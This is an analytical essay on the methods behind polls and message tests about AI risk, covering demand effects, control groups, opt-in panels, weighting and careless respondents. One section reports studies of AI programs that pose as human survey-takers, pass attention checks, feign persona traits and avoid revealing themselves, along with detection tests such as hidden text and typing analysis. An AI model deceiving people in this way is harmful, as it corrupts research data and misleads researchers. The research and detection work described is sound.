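Even in a good experiment, a small effect may come from demand, meaning that respondents guess the purpose and give the answers they think are wanted. As a worst case, Mummolo and Peterson looked at respondents who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment, and found that the next one affected them about six points more than other people. That gap could easily be chance, but if it were real and due entirely to demand, it would add two to three points to an average effect. When they subtracted three points from each of 40 published effects, only two lost statistical significance. The problem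 could be worse for AI messages, because many of their effects are tiny. AI Impacts' arguments raised estimates of the risk of catastrophe by about 1.3 points, so three points of demand could account for all of it.

The fourth experiment by Winichakul and colleagues shows the same danger. It normally finds no difference between groups, but pushing the groups in opposite directions produced a false difference in the larger online samples. Few sponsors would push respondents that hard, but ineffective slogans are common enough, and with thousands of respondents even a slight push in favour of one could look like a significant effect.

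Demand effects might also be small because respondents aren't reading closely, a possibility discussed in the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019). Mummolo and Peterson found some support for this, since many people couldn't pick out the hypothesis minutes after being told it. If so, attentive respondents might be more prone to demand effects than the averages suggest, and the averages would also understate the message's effect on people who read it.

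### What Teneo's control group adds

Teneo's experiment with arguments for AI shows what a sponsor can learn from a control group. Support ranged from 45% to 56% among people who had read different arguments. Teneo could have ranked the arguments from those figures alone, but it needed the control group to find that the argument about safe and responsible development left support unchanged.

Testing several arguments at once also gives a rough check on demand effects. All five passages favoured AI and were about the same length, so each gave respondents much the same clue about the purpose. If people had mainly been trying to please, all five should have raised support, yet two barely moved it. Support was 55.6% among people who read the public services argument and 47.6% among the 1,312 who read one of the other four. Reading something favourable about AI can't by itself explain that eight-point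 gap, because both groups had done so.

Teneo discloses more than most commercial firms. Its appendix has the full text of each argument, the size of each group and the statistical tests, which is enough to check its decision to drop people who answered "don't know" about their support for AI. Assuming that Teneo lists the groups in the same order throughout, it dropped ten people who had read the public services argument and three from the control group. If we count them as not supporting AI, the gap in support between the two groups shrinks from 10.4 points to 9.2. The smaller gap is still significant on its own (*p* is about 0.018), but not after the standard correction for testing five arguments, which requires a *p* below 0.01. The public services argument probably did raise support, but Teneo summarizes the result more confidently than the evidence justifies.

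Teneo doesn't mention a preregistration, a public record of the planned analysis made before collecting the data, so readers can't tell whether it decided in advance to drop the "don't know" answers. It also doesn't report whether it corrected for testing five arguments, whether respondents guessed the purpose, or whether it asked anyone again later.

Teneo's press release, *How Improving the NHS and Public Services Can Transform the UK's Views*, goes beyond the experiment's results when it describes a rise from a "referendum-losing 45% to a referendum-winning 56%". Support of 45% wouldn't necessarily lose a referendum. In the control group, 33% opposed the increasing use of AI and 21% were neutral, so supporters already made up about 58% of the people who took a side.

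### Designing a better test

The most valuable improvement is to assign people at random to see the message or not. Sponsors can still ask the question beforehand as well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes experiments in which UK adults gave their opinions before and after a conversation, with a control group. The earlier answer makes the result more precise because it accounts for much of the variation between people. If the correlation between first and second answers is *r*, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the sampling error by √(1 − *r*²). With a correlation of 0.8, the error falls by 40%, as much as if the sample were nearly three times as large.

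Asking people the same question before and after a message could make them suspicious or keen to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that these worries were largely unfounded and recommended asking beforehand whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. A cautious sponsor could ask the question beforehand in only a random half of the sample and check whether the message has a different effect in that half.

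The control group should also read a message about AI, of similar length but with no mention of danger. If it reads nothing, part of the difference between the groups may come from the topic rather than the warning, because only one group has been prompted to think about AI. AI Impacts tried to provide such a message with an argument about music production, but introduced it as a reason to worry.

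A test with a comparison group may also fail to show whether a message works if both groups read much of the same material. In Travis M.'s *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI problems after reading either a one-sentence definition of each or the definition plus a longer description. Concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer text on a scale from 0 to 4, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.3 points. The report concludes that more information is unlikely to change people's minds much. But both groups read about all 16 problems, so the experiment measures the effect of extra detail, not of hearing the warnings. Participants also rated their general concern at the start and end, but Travis M. doesn't report how much it changed.

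A sponsor could easily hide the purpose by putting the AI question among others about energy and health, or by showing the warning as one of several news items. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment on racial attitudes whose participants were told it was about "people and places in the news". They doubt that such cover stories are usually needed, and deceiving people raises ethical problems. Mixing in other topics seems a sensible compromise, since it makes the purpose harder to guess without telling anyone something false.

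The last improvement is to survey the same people again a few weeks later, to see how much of the change lasts once AI is no longer on their minds. This would probably reduce demand effects too, especially if the second survey looked unrelated to the first. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long its effect lasted, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If that held here, and if the whole 6.8 points were persuasion, about 3.4 points would remain.

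Follow-ups are expensive because some people don't come back, and those who do may be the ones the message impressed. Kestin and Soares lost 40 of their 129 respondents in about an hour. A sponsor should therefore try to reach the control group too and report how many people dropped out of each group. It also needs a bigger sample, because detecting an effect half as large with the same certainty takes four times as many people. Teneo had about 325 people in each group, so if half of its public services effect had faded, it would have needed about 1,300 per group to answer the second time.

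## Who answers: paid volunteers from online panels

The AI Policy Institute presents its June 2026 survey as evidence of what US voters want. The 1,007 respondents came from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for payment. Most AI message tests use such panels because they are cheap and fast. Members of a probability-based panel also answer mostly online, but nobody can volunteer to join. The organisers invite people picked at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population.

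### How a volunteer reaches a survey

Panel companies find volunteers through social media advertisements, mobile apps and customer loyalty lists, according to slides from the National Academies (2024). Each source attracts different people. *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble* (Bilgen and Dutwin, 2026) gives the example of a panel tied to a travel rewards programme, which will have too many frequent flyers.

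A pollster who needs a thousand respondents can buy them from one panel or from an exchange that pools many. The institute used an exchange called Cint. In the conference talk *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026), the head of a US polling firm, reports that sites such as Cint list hundreds of panels but apparently give no details of how each one recruits and manages its members. One panel company told Langer that it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to mean a banner advertisement.

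Software called a router often assigns volunteers to surveys. In Langer's example, the router asks people whether they drink beer and sends those who do to a survey about beer. The rest may go on to a political survey, which then contains no beer drinkers. A router could likewise send programmers to a survey about software and leave too few of them for a poll on AI. The pollster usually can't see this happening.

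Many pollsters also set quotas, such as a fixed number of women over 65. Quotas give the sample the right mix on the chosen traits, but pollsters fill each quota with whoever responds. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) calls for a description of the websites, lists or other sources behind an opt-in sample. The institute's report names the exchange but none of the panels, so readers can't judge what kind of volunteer those panels attract.

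Recruiting a probability-based panel takes much more work. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, uses the AmeriSpeak panel, for which NORC picks households at random from a list covering about 97% of US households and contacts them by post, email, telephone and personal visits. About 25% of the households joined, and 35% of the panel members invited to the June 2026 poll completed it. Multiplying these rates gives a response rate of 8.7%, which doesn't account for people who joined the panel and later left. These panels pay their members too, and most of the people they approach never take part.

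### What weighting can repair

Weighting makes some respondents count for more than others. If 40% of a sample has a degree but only 30% of the target population does, each graduate gets a weight of 30/40, or 0.75, and everyone else gets 70/60, or about 1.17. The institute weighted its sample by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

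This works if the graduates on the panel think like other graduates, and the non-graduates like other non-graduates. If they don't, weighting can make the result worse, as in this invented example:

| | Share of population | Share of sample | Worried about AI in the population | Worried about AI in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Non-graduates | 60% | 40% | 50% | 70% |

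If half the population is worried, a raw sample that gives 58% overstates the worry. Weighting by education raises the figure to 62%, because it gives more influence to the non-graduates in the sample, who are the unrepresentative ones. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) describes the same problem with political interest and notes that it also affects probability samples.

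Swasey (2026) explains in *Polling has become a playground for grifters, liars, and frauds* that pollsters can try to correct a skew in race, gender or age, but that the interest in politics that leads people to volunteer for polls is much harder to correct for. In polls about AI, familiarity with the technology could matter just as much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey using a probability-based panel, found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users.

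In the Annenberg sample, 21% were non-users, 45% light users and 34% heavy users, and 39% overall expected a negative impact. If an opt-in panel had 10% non-users, 40% light users and 50% heavy users, and each group held the same views as in the Annenberg sample, the overall figure would be about 36%. Even a panel tilted this strongly towards heavy users would therefore understate pessimism by only about three points. The error would be larger if panel members also differed from other people who use AI as much as they do.

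### What the margin of error covers

For a result near 50%, a simple random sample of 1,007 people has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,007), or about 3.1 points. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for its survey of that size. This makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people, since (1.96 × 0.5/0.042)² ≈ 545.

Most of the loss probably comes from weighting. When a few people count several times as much as others, the result depends heavily on who they happen to be. Statisticians call the ratio of the two sample sizes the design effect, which here is 1,007/545, or about 1.85. If the average weight is 1, the design effect is roughly 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation. In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), a poll of 1,000 adults, the standard deviation was 0.599, which gives a design effect of 1.36 and the 3.6-point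 margin of error YouGov reported. The weights ranged from 0.16 to 6.5, so the person with the highest weight counted about 40 times as much as the person with the lowest.

The same arithmetic works for other polls, including the undated AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* and the June 2026 edition of Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

| Poll | Type of sample | Respondents | Reported margin | Equivalent random sample |
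|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Opt-in | 1,007 | 4.2 points | About 545 |
| AI Policy Institute, *AIPI Survey* | Opt-in | 1,053 | 4.9 points | About 400 |
| YouGov, August 2023 | Opt-in | 1,000 | 3.6 points | About 740 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Probability-based | 1,320 | 3.5 points | About 790 |
| AP-NORC, June 2026 | Probability-based | 3,040 | 2.8 points | About 1,225 |
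| Pew, June 2026 | Probability-based | 3,488 | 1.8 points | About 3,000 |

Probability-based panels lose precision too. AP-NORC lost more than half of its precision, largely because it deliberately interviewed extra Jewish respondents and then weighted them down. The institute deserves credit for reporting a margin of error of 4.2 points instead of the more flattering 3.1.

But the 4.2-point margin covers only sampling noise and the extra noise from weighting, not any bias from the kind of person who joins a panel. Suppose that bias is five points on some question. The margin implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the typical total error is √(2.1² + 5²), or 5.4 points. Doubling the sample would reduce it only to 5.2.

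Langer quotes older AAPOR guidance that calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". AAPOR's 2020 code allows pollsters to report one if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. The institute's report gives the margin without describing a model.

### Testing samples against known facts

To measure the bias, researchers ask questions whose answers they already know from government records or very large official surveys. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes the best-known US test. In June and July 2021, Pew surveyed 29,937 adults through three probability-based panels and three opt-in sources, about 5,000 people from each. It weighted all six samples in the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks, on subjects such as health, work and voting. Pew Research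 Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* gives the errors for particular groups:

| Group | Average error, opt-in | Average error, probability-based |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Ages 65 and over | 2.6 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |

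The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12, but Pew Research Center reports that they were accurate on how people had voted in 2020. A sample can therefore match an election result and still be badly wrong about other things. The institute weighted its sample to match the 2024 vote, so the match is little evidence that the sample is accurate on AI.

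Pew attributes much of the error in opt-in polls to people who say yes to almost everything, many of whom probably lie about being young or Hispanic. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) found these respondents concentrated in the same two groups in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people. Weighting can't correct this, because it relies on the ages and ethnicities that respondents report.

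Probability-based panels also made one large error, overstating turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points. People who agree to join them are more politically engaged than average. This would matter to a campaign that wants to know how many people would take action on AI.

### How far the benchmarks apply

Enns and Marshall object to using Pew's study as evidence against opt-in samples in general. They work for Verasight, which sells both opt-in and probability-based samples, and argue that Pew tested poor examples. Two of the three opt-in sources drew partly or wholly on exchanges, and all three used simple quotas instead of more sophisticated selection. They also point out that only about 2 or 3% of people invited to a typical probability-based survey complete it, so those samples also consist of unusual people. Enns and a colleague examined 81 polls with probability samples from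 the last two months of the 2020 presidential campaign, and all of them overestimated Joe Biden's vote share.

This objection has some merit, but it doesn't help the institute. Its sample came from an exchange, and its report describes weighting on five traits but no advanced method of selecting respondents. Pew's results are therefore a fairly good guide to samples like this one, though they may not apply as well to better ones.

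In the newest comparison, from Slovenia, Vehovar and Čehovin (2026, *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*) put the same questions as high-quality official and academic surveys to about 1,500 members of each kind of panel, and compared 1,034 results. They measured relative bias, which is the error as a share of the true figure. A two-point error is a relative bias of 40% if the true figure is 5%, but 4% if the true figure is 50%. The median was 14% for the probability-based panel and 16% for the opt-in panel. When they recalculated Pew's US results in the same way, the medians were 12% and 29%.

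The Slovenian opt-in sample came from the country's largest commercial panel rather than an exchange, which may help explain why it did so well. Differences between the two countries could also explain it. Either way, the result shows that volunteer samples can be nearly as accurate as random ones.

Which mix of respondents looks most accurate also depends on the benchmark. Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 respondents from a large US survey, varying the mix of the two types. A purely probability-based sample gave the best estimates of internet access, but not of childbirths.

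Bilgen and Dutwin disagree with Enns and Marshall and call opt-in surveys a blind gamble. They also have a commercial interest, since they work for NORC, which sells access to AmeriSpeak. Dutwin (2025) is more moderate, saying that opt-in samples often come close to national benchmarks but are less reliable for subgroups.

None of these studies can measure the error in polls of opinion about AI, because there is no official record of those opinions to check against. But if errors of about six points are typical for samples like the institute's, they could reverse its narrow leads, though not its largest ones. No plausible sampling bias would reverse the 78% to 8% preference for mandatory standards over no regulation. The 47% to 38% preference for a regulated data centre over a ban would reverse if the first figure were five points too high and the second five points too low.

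### The same month, three polls on AI

In June 2026, Pew, Annenberg and the institute all asked Americans for a general judgement of AI:

| | AI Policy Institute | Pew | Annenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Opt-in, likely voters | Probability-based, all adults | Probability-based, all adults |
| Question | Excited about AI's growth or concerned about its risks? | How does more AI in daily life make you feel? | What impact will AI have on the US over 10 years? |
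| Negative | 56% more concerned | 52% more concerned | 39% negative |
| Positive | 18% more excited | 9% more excited | 18% positive |
| Middle | 19% totally neutral | 37% equally concerned and excited | 35% equal |
| Not sure or no answer | 6% | 1% | 8% |

The institute's figure for concern is four points above Pew's, and the margin for the difference is about 4.6 points, so the gap could be chance. The nine-point gap in the share who were excited is too large for chance, but the answer options could easily account for it. Pew's survey gave people with mixed feelings an obvious choice, while some of them probably chose "somewhat excited" in the institute's survey, where that answer made up 13 of the 18 points for excitement.

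The populations also differ. Likely voters tend to be older than other adults, and older people were more concerned in the institute's survey, so restricting the poll to voters may have raised its figure. The earlier questions about the dangers of AI may have raised it too. A change in opinion between the polls probably doesn't explain the difference, since Pew's figure for concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. The institute's claim that most voters are more concerned than excited is therefore well supported. The much lower Annenberg figure is consistent with it, because people can feel uneasy about AI and still expect its good and bad effects to balance out.

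Annenberg's survey also supports the institute's broader message about regulation. In it, 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. The question included no arguments and went to randomly selected people, so it is stronger evidence than the institute's own questions that people want more regulation in general.

Some of the institute's findings about age groups look less reliable. It reports concern among 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% of those 65 and over, the widest demographic split in its study. In the Annenberg survey, younger adults were more pessimistic, with 47% of those under 30 expecting a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The institute also found that only 50% of its youngest group preferred mandatory federal review of AI models, compared with 65% of all voters.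 Annenberg found almost no difference by age in the share who said the government had done too little (74% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest).

This may be because the questions differed. Older people might feel more worried about AI while expecting it to change less within ten years. People who pretend to be young and click at random would also pull the young group's answers towards the middle, making young people look less concerned and less keen on regulation than they are. Opt-in samples have their largest errors among young adults, so the age gap needs checking in a probability-based panel before anyone builds a campaign on it.

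The institute's heading "Partisan differences are negligible" needs similar caution. Democrats and Republicans were within about six points of each other on the institute's main safety questions. But in the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. Part of that gap probably reflects Democrats' views of a Republican administration, because the question was about what the government has done so far. Some of the institute's questions also used an agree/disagree format, which could have hidden a real difference by pushing both parties towards agreement.

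### The statement on extinction

Polls on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement are easier to compare because they used the same sentence. In 2023, 70% of voters agreed with it in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, and 59% of US adults agreed in a poll by Rethink Priorities. Both polls used online volunteers, so the 11-point gap doesn't come from a difference between opt-in and probability-based samples.

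Neutral answers are one likely cause of the gap. Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, so 15% took neither side. If they had split in the same proportions as the rest, 69% (59/85) would have agreed. The answer options could therefore explain nearly all of the gap if the institute's respondents had no neutral choice, and less if they had one. The rest could come from surveying voters instead of all adults, or from differences between the panels.

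Rethink Priorities later asked 1,101 people from the same recruitment website, Prolific, about the same statement, and 31% disagreed. It warned readers not to compare this with the earlier 26%, because the new sample was smaller and unweighted. Sponsors rarely give such warnings, and without one a reader could mistake the change of method for growing scepticism about extinction.

### The 2023 check by YouGov

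The AI Policy Institute defends its samples by citing a validation study. In 2023 it commissioned YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and target population. The institute says the results "tracked closely across items" and concludes that its method produces estimates consistent with those of an established pollster.

The institute's report doesn't list the questions or give the two sets of results, so "closely" could mean within two points or within seven. Two unbiased polls with margins of error of about four points each would often differ by three or four points by chance, so readers need to see both results for every question to judge the match. YouGov also ran polls for the institute whose results are public. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* describes one in which 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and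 23% supported it. But these results can't serve as a check without matching figures from the institute's usual panels.

YouGov's respondents are also volunteers, who sign up and then confirm by email, according to a description of YouGov's recruitment. YouGov chooses among them more carefully than it would with a simple quota. It uses a method that YouGov (2026) calls sample matching, which selects panel members who resemble the people in a detailed dataset on the target population, such as a large census survey. For its August 2023 poll, YouGov also weighted responses by more traits than the institute did, including party identification and voter registration.

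Agreement with YouGov therefore makes it less likely that the institute's results came from a weighting mistake or one especially bad panel. According to YouGov's *Pew Research*, YouGov was more accurate than its competitors in an earlier Pew test, so it is a better benchmark than most opt-in firms.

But the two pollsters could agree and both be wrong. If people who join survey panels are more worried about AI than other people of the same age, education and party, both polls would overstate worry by similar amounts. Both polls also used the same wording, so they share any bias in the questions, and their agreement can't support the institute's claim that its questions were balanced.

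The check is also three years old, and an exchange's mix of panels can change. Langer recounts that even YouGov apologised for a 2024 study of British church attendance after finding that it had failed to switch on some of its fraud controls. A more convincing test would be to ask a probability-based panel a dozen of the institute's questions and publish both sets of answers.

### When a biased sample still measures persuasion

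A sample that gives the wrong level of opinion can still give the right persuasion effect, because the effect is a difference between two groups with the same bias. Suppose 30% of the population uses AI heavily, but 60% of a panel does. Without any message, 40% of heavy users and 60% of everyone else support AI rules. The control group would then show 48% support, six points below the true figure of 54%. If a warning raises support by eight points among both heavy users and everyone else, the experiment will still show an eight-point effect.

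The panel's make-up matters only if the message affects the two kinds of people differently:

error in the effect = (heavy users' share of the panel − their share of the population) × (effect on heavy users − effect on everyone else)

If the warning raises support by 2 points among heavy users and 10 among everyone else, the error is 0.3 × (−8), or −2.4 points. The experiment would measure an effect of 5.2 points instead of the true 7.6.

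In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 pairs of original experiments and replications, with more than 100,000 responses. The effects in convenience samples generally matched those in nationally representative ones, mainly because the treatments worked about equally well on different groups. There were exceptions, and the evidence predates today's arguments about AI, but the findings are still a good reason not to dismiss an experiment like Teneo's just because its respondents may not resemble the public.

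Arguments about AI may be one of the exceptions. At the Harvard book talk, newcomers to the subject raised their estimates much more often than people who already knew it well. That evidence is weak, but if newcomers are easier to persuade and panels have too few of them, experiments will understate the effect on the public. Panel members who have already taken several surveys about AI may also have seen the arguments before.

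Inattention can make a measured effect too small or too large. People who answer at random don't respond to any message, so if they make up 15% of the sample, a true effect of 8 points shrinks to 6.8. But people who pay little attention may react more to how a question is phrased. Langer quotes a 2026 study by Pape and Price, which found that disengagement was much less common in probability panels and that question wording had less effect there. An opt-in test that compares two phrasings of a policy could therefore exaggerate how much the phrasing matters to the public.

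A sponsor can check for some of these problems cheaply. Before showing the message, it can ask people how often they use AI and how much they have heard about its risks, then report the effect separately for each group. If the effects differ, the sponsor can average them, weighting each by the group's share in a probability-based survey. In the example above, this would correct the estimate from 5.2 points to 7.6.

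## Careless, dishonest and automated answers

In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an online opt-in survey whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of respondents who claimed to be Hispanic. The real share rounds to zero. These false answers are easy to spot, but people like this also answer questions about AI, where a false answer looks the same as a sincere one.

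Some survey respondents are honest about who they are but skim the questions or skip the message. Others invent an age or a job to qualify, or click through as fast as possible to get paid. Pew calls people who make no effort to answer truthfully "bogus respondents". Some of this fraud is organised. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people swap tips on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering worker ID numbers for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. Some people now hand the whole survey to an AI program.

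Fraud concentrates in opt-in panels because it pays there. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel get fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so cheating there would bring in about $22 a month. Pew has a stake in this comparison because it runs a probability-based panel, but the difference in incentives is real.

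### How many respondents are bogus

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It found that 4% to 7% of respondents in the widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that they tended to pick positive answers instead of answering at random. A "yes" or "agree" option will therefore attract a disproportionate number of careless answers.

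Mercer's survey from November 2024 is more recent and especially relevant to AI polls, because its respondents came from Cint, the exchange that the AI Policy Institute used. Mercer asked about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim:

| Claim | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Uses Fizzypress, an invented social media platform | 6% |
| Received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920 | 9% |
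| Has visited the International Space Station | 10% |
| Has served on a Polar-class icebreaker | 8% |

In total, 18% said yes to at least one, and 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions. In an earlier Pew study with a similar test, 8% of opt-in respondents did the latter, compared with 1% to 2% in probability-based panels. So the careless share of a sample like this could be 7% or 18%, depending on the definition. Mercer deliberately did not screen respondents, so a pollster who does should start with fewer bad answers.

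### AI programs that fill in surveys

Ordinary attention checks offer little protection against AI. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses an OpenAI model to answer surveys. Westwood gave it an invented age, education and home state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, misspelled more words when its character had less schooling, and usually declined tasks that would have suggested it wasn't human, such as reciting the US Constitution. Completing a survey this way cost about five cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

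Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 programs instructed to favour one candidate would have been enough to change who was ahead.

This shows that a program can pass as a person, but not how often that happens, as Westwood acknowledges. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for the experiments without making the program type them into a survey page, so the trials didn't test one of the best ways to catch such a program, which is to watch how it types.

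Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a single survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a panel that tracks devices and past behaviour. This is a good objection, but their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is weaker. Westwood's manuscript links to the code that generates the answers, and he withheld only the scripts that submit them. The journal rejected their reply. One of the five co-authors works for the recruitment platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

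Prolific also funded a study that found little AI use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text probably not written by a human. The figure was about 16% for Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector classified all 249 test cases correctly, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. The study used participants with high approval ratings, so it may understate the problem in cheaper samples.

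The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on AI programs and on 211 people whom they surveyed in person. Five tests caught many of the programs but almost none of the people. The most effective one measured typing speed, rhythm and pasting. Another hid instructions in transparent text that a program could read but a person couldn't see. Zhang and colleagues then used these five tests on seven online platforms:

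| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

These rates of AI use are approximate, because someone at home may also fail by looking up an answer or pasting text. The samples are also small. With 76 respondents, Cint's true failure rate could be from about 6% to 21%.

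Asking a chatbot for help with a survey is probably much more common than having it complete the whole survey. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Such help should affect AI message tests less, because they consist mostly of questions with fixed answer options, where a chatbot saves little effort.

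For now, the main protection against automated answers is their cost. An expert who knew Zhang and colleagues' tests in advance built a program that the tests never detected, but the program took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) call this "not very reassuring" in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, because AI is getting cheaper and each published test shows fraudsters what to avoid. The price also wouldn't stop someone who wanted to influence a poll rather than make money. Fifty fake respondents would cost about $310, although whoever ran them would still have to get them onto the panel.

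In polls about AI, undetected AI answers could make the public look more relaxed about the technology than it is. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing those who failed lowered Mechanical Turk's average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average among people surveyed in person.

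### How careless answers inflate a rare belief

For a yes/no question, the effect of careless answers is easy to calculate. If *c* is the careless share of the sample:

observed share = (1 − *c*) × true share + *c* × careless yes rate

Suppose 8% of respondents are careless and half of them say yes. A belief that 5% of people hold will appear to have 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 50% = 8.6% support, which overstates it by nearly three-quarters. The distortion is much smaller for a more common belief. If the poll shows 27%, the true share is (27% − 4%)/0.92, or 25%.

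Polls can greatly overestimate how many people hold a rare belief. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) called this result almost certainly wrong, and UnHerd reported that Pew put the real figure closer to 3%. Carelessness could turn 3% into 20% if about 36% of the young respondents were careless and half of those said yes, or if about 18% were careless and all of those said yes. Such high rates are more plausible for young people than for a whole sample, because bogus respondents often pretend to be young.

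The Argument, a US magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters about AI in May and June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

Carelessness can explain a few points of the 27%, but not most of it. If 8% of respondents were careless and all of them answered "likely", the true figure would still be about 21%. If careless respondents answered "likely" half the time, 54% of the sample would have to be careless to produce the whole 27%. The Argument gets its respondents from Verasight, whose methodology statement for another survey (Verasight, 2026) says the final sample included only people who passed all its quality checks. If The Argument's poll used the same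 rule, 8% is probably too high, unless AI programs passed the checks.

Carelessness also cannot explain the gap between the two answers. If the list had 15 issues and careless respondents picked two at random, about 13% of them would pick AI, compared with 6% of the full sample. Careless answers would then have raised both figures, and correcting for them would give about 25% who think extinction is likely and just over 5% who put AI in their top two.

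One of the two questions asks how likely a named danger is, while the other measures how important voters think AI is compared with every other issue. A voter who answered "likely" could still rank AI third, expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that politicians can prevent it, so the headline's "don't care" goes too far. Others may have answered "likely" without much thought.

Jain and a colleague argue, plausibly, that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives, but these two questions don't test that. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two. This means roughly a third of those who prioritised AI thought extinction was likely, compared with about 27% of everyone else. Rounding makes the one-third figure very uncertain, but it weakly suggests that many voters who care most about AI have other reasons,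 such as jobs. A follow-up poll could ask people when they expect extinction, how sure they are and whether government could prevent it.

### How inattention hides a message's effect

Inattentive panel members dilute a message's effect by a predictable amount:

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × effect on people who take in the message

Here *c* is the share who ignore it. If 20% do, a true effect of 5 points appears as 4 points. The sampling error stays the same, so the sponsor needs (5/4)², or about 1.6, times as many respondents to detect the smaller effect. Starting from 50% support, an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result requires about 1,570 people per group for a 5-point effect and about 2,450 for a 4-point effect.

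Neither figure predicts what a campaign will achieve, because voters may ignore a message more often than paid respondents do.

Inattention also makes messages look more alike, because it shrinks all the differences between them by the same proportion. Suppose 70% of attentive people find message A convincing and 50% find message B convincing. If 20% of the sample call everything convincing, the results will be 76% and 60%. Both messages look better, but A's lead falls from 20 points to 16. In a MaxDiff test, random picks give every message an average score of zero, so if 20% of the sample picked at random, scores of +40 and −40 would shrink to +32 and −32. A sponsor might wrongly conclude that the choice of message hardly matters.

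Careless respondents can also make a weaker message come out ahead if everyone sees the options in the same order. Across 13 questions in Mercer's survey, putting an answer first raised its share by an average of 7 points. Removing people who failed the trap questions cut the increase to 3 points. Any test in which respondents choose between messages should therefore randomize the order of the messages for each respondent.

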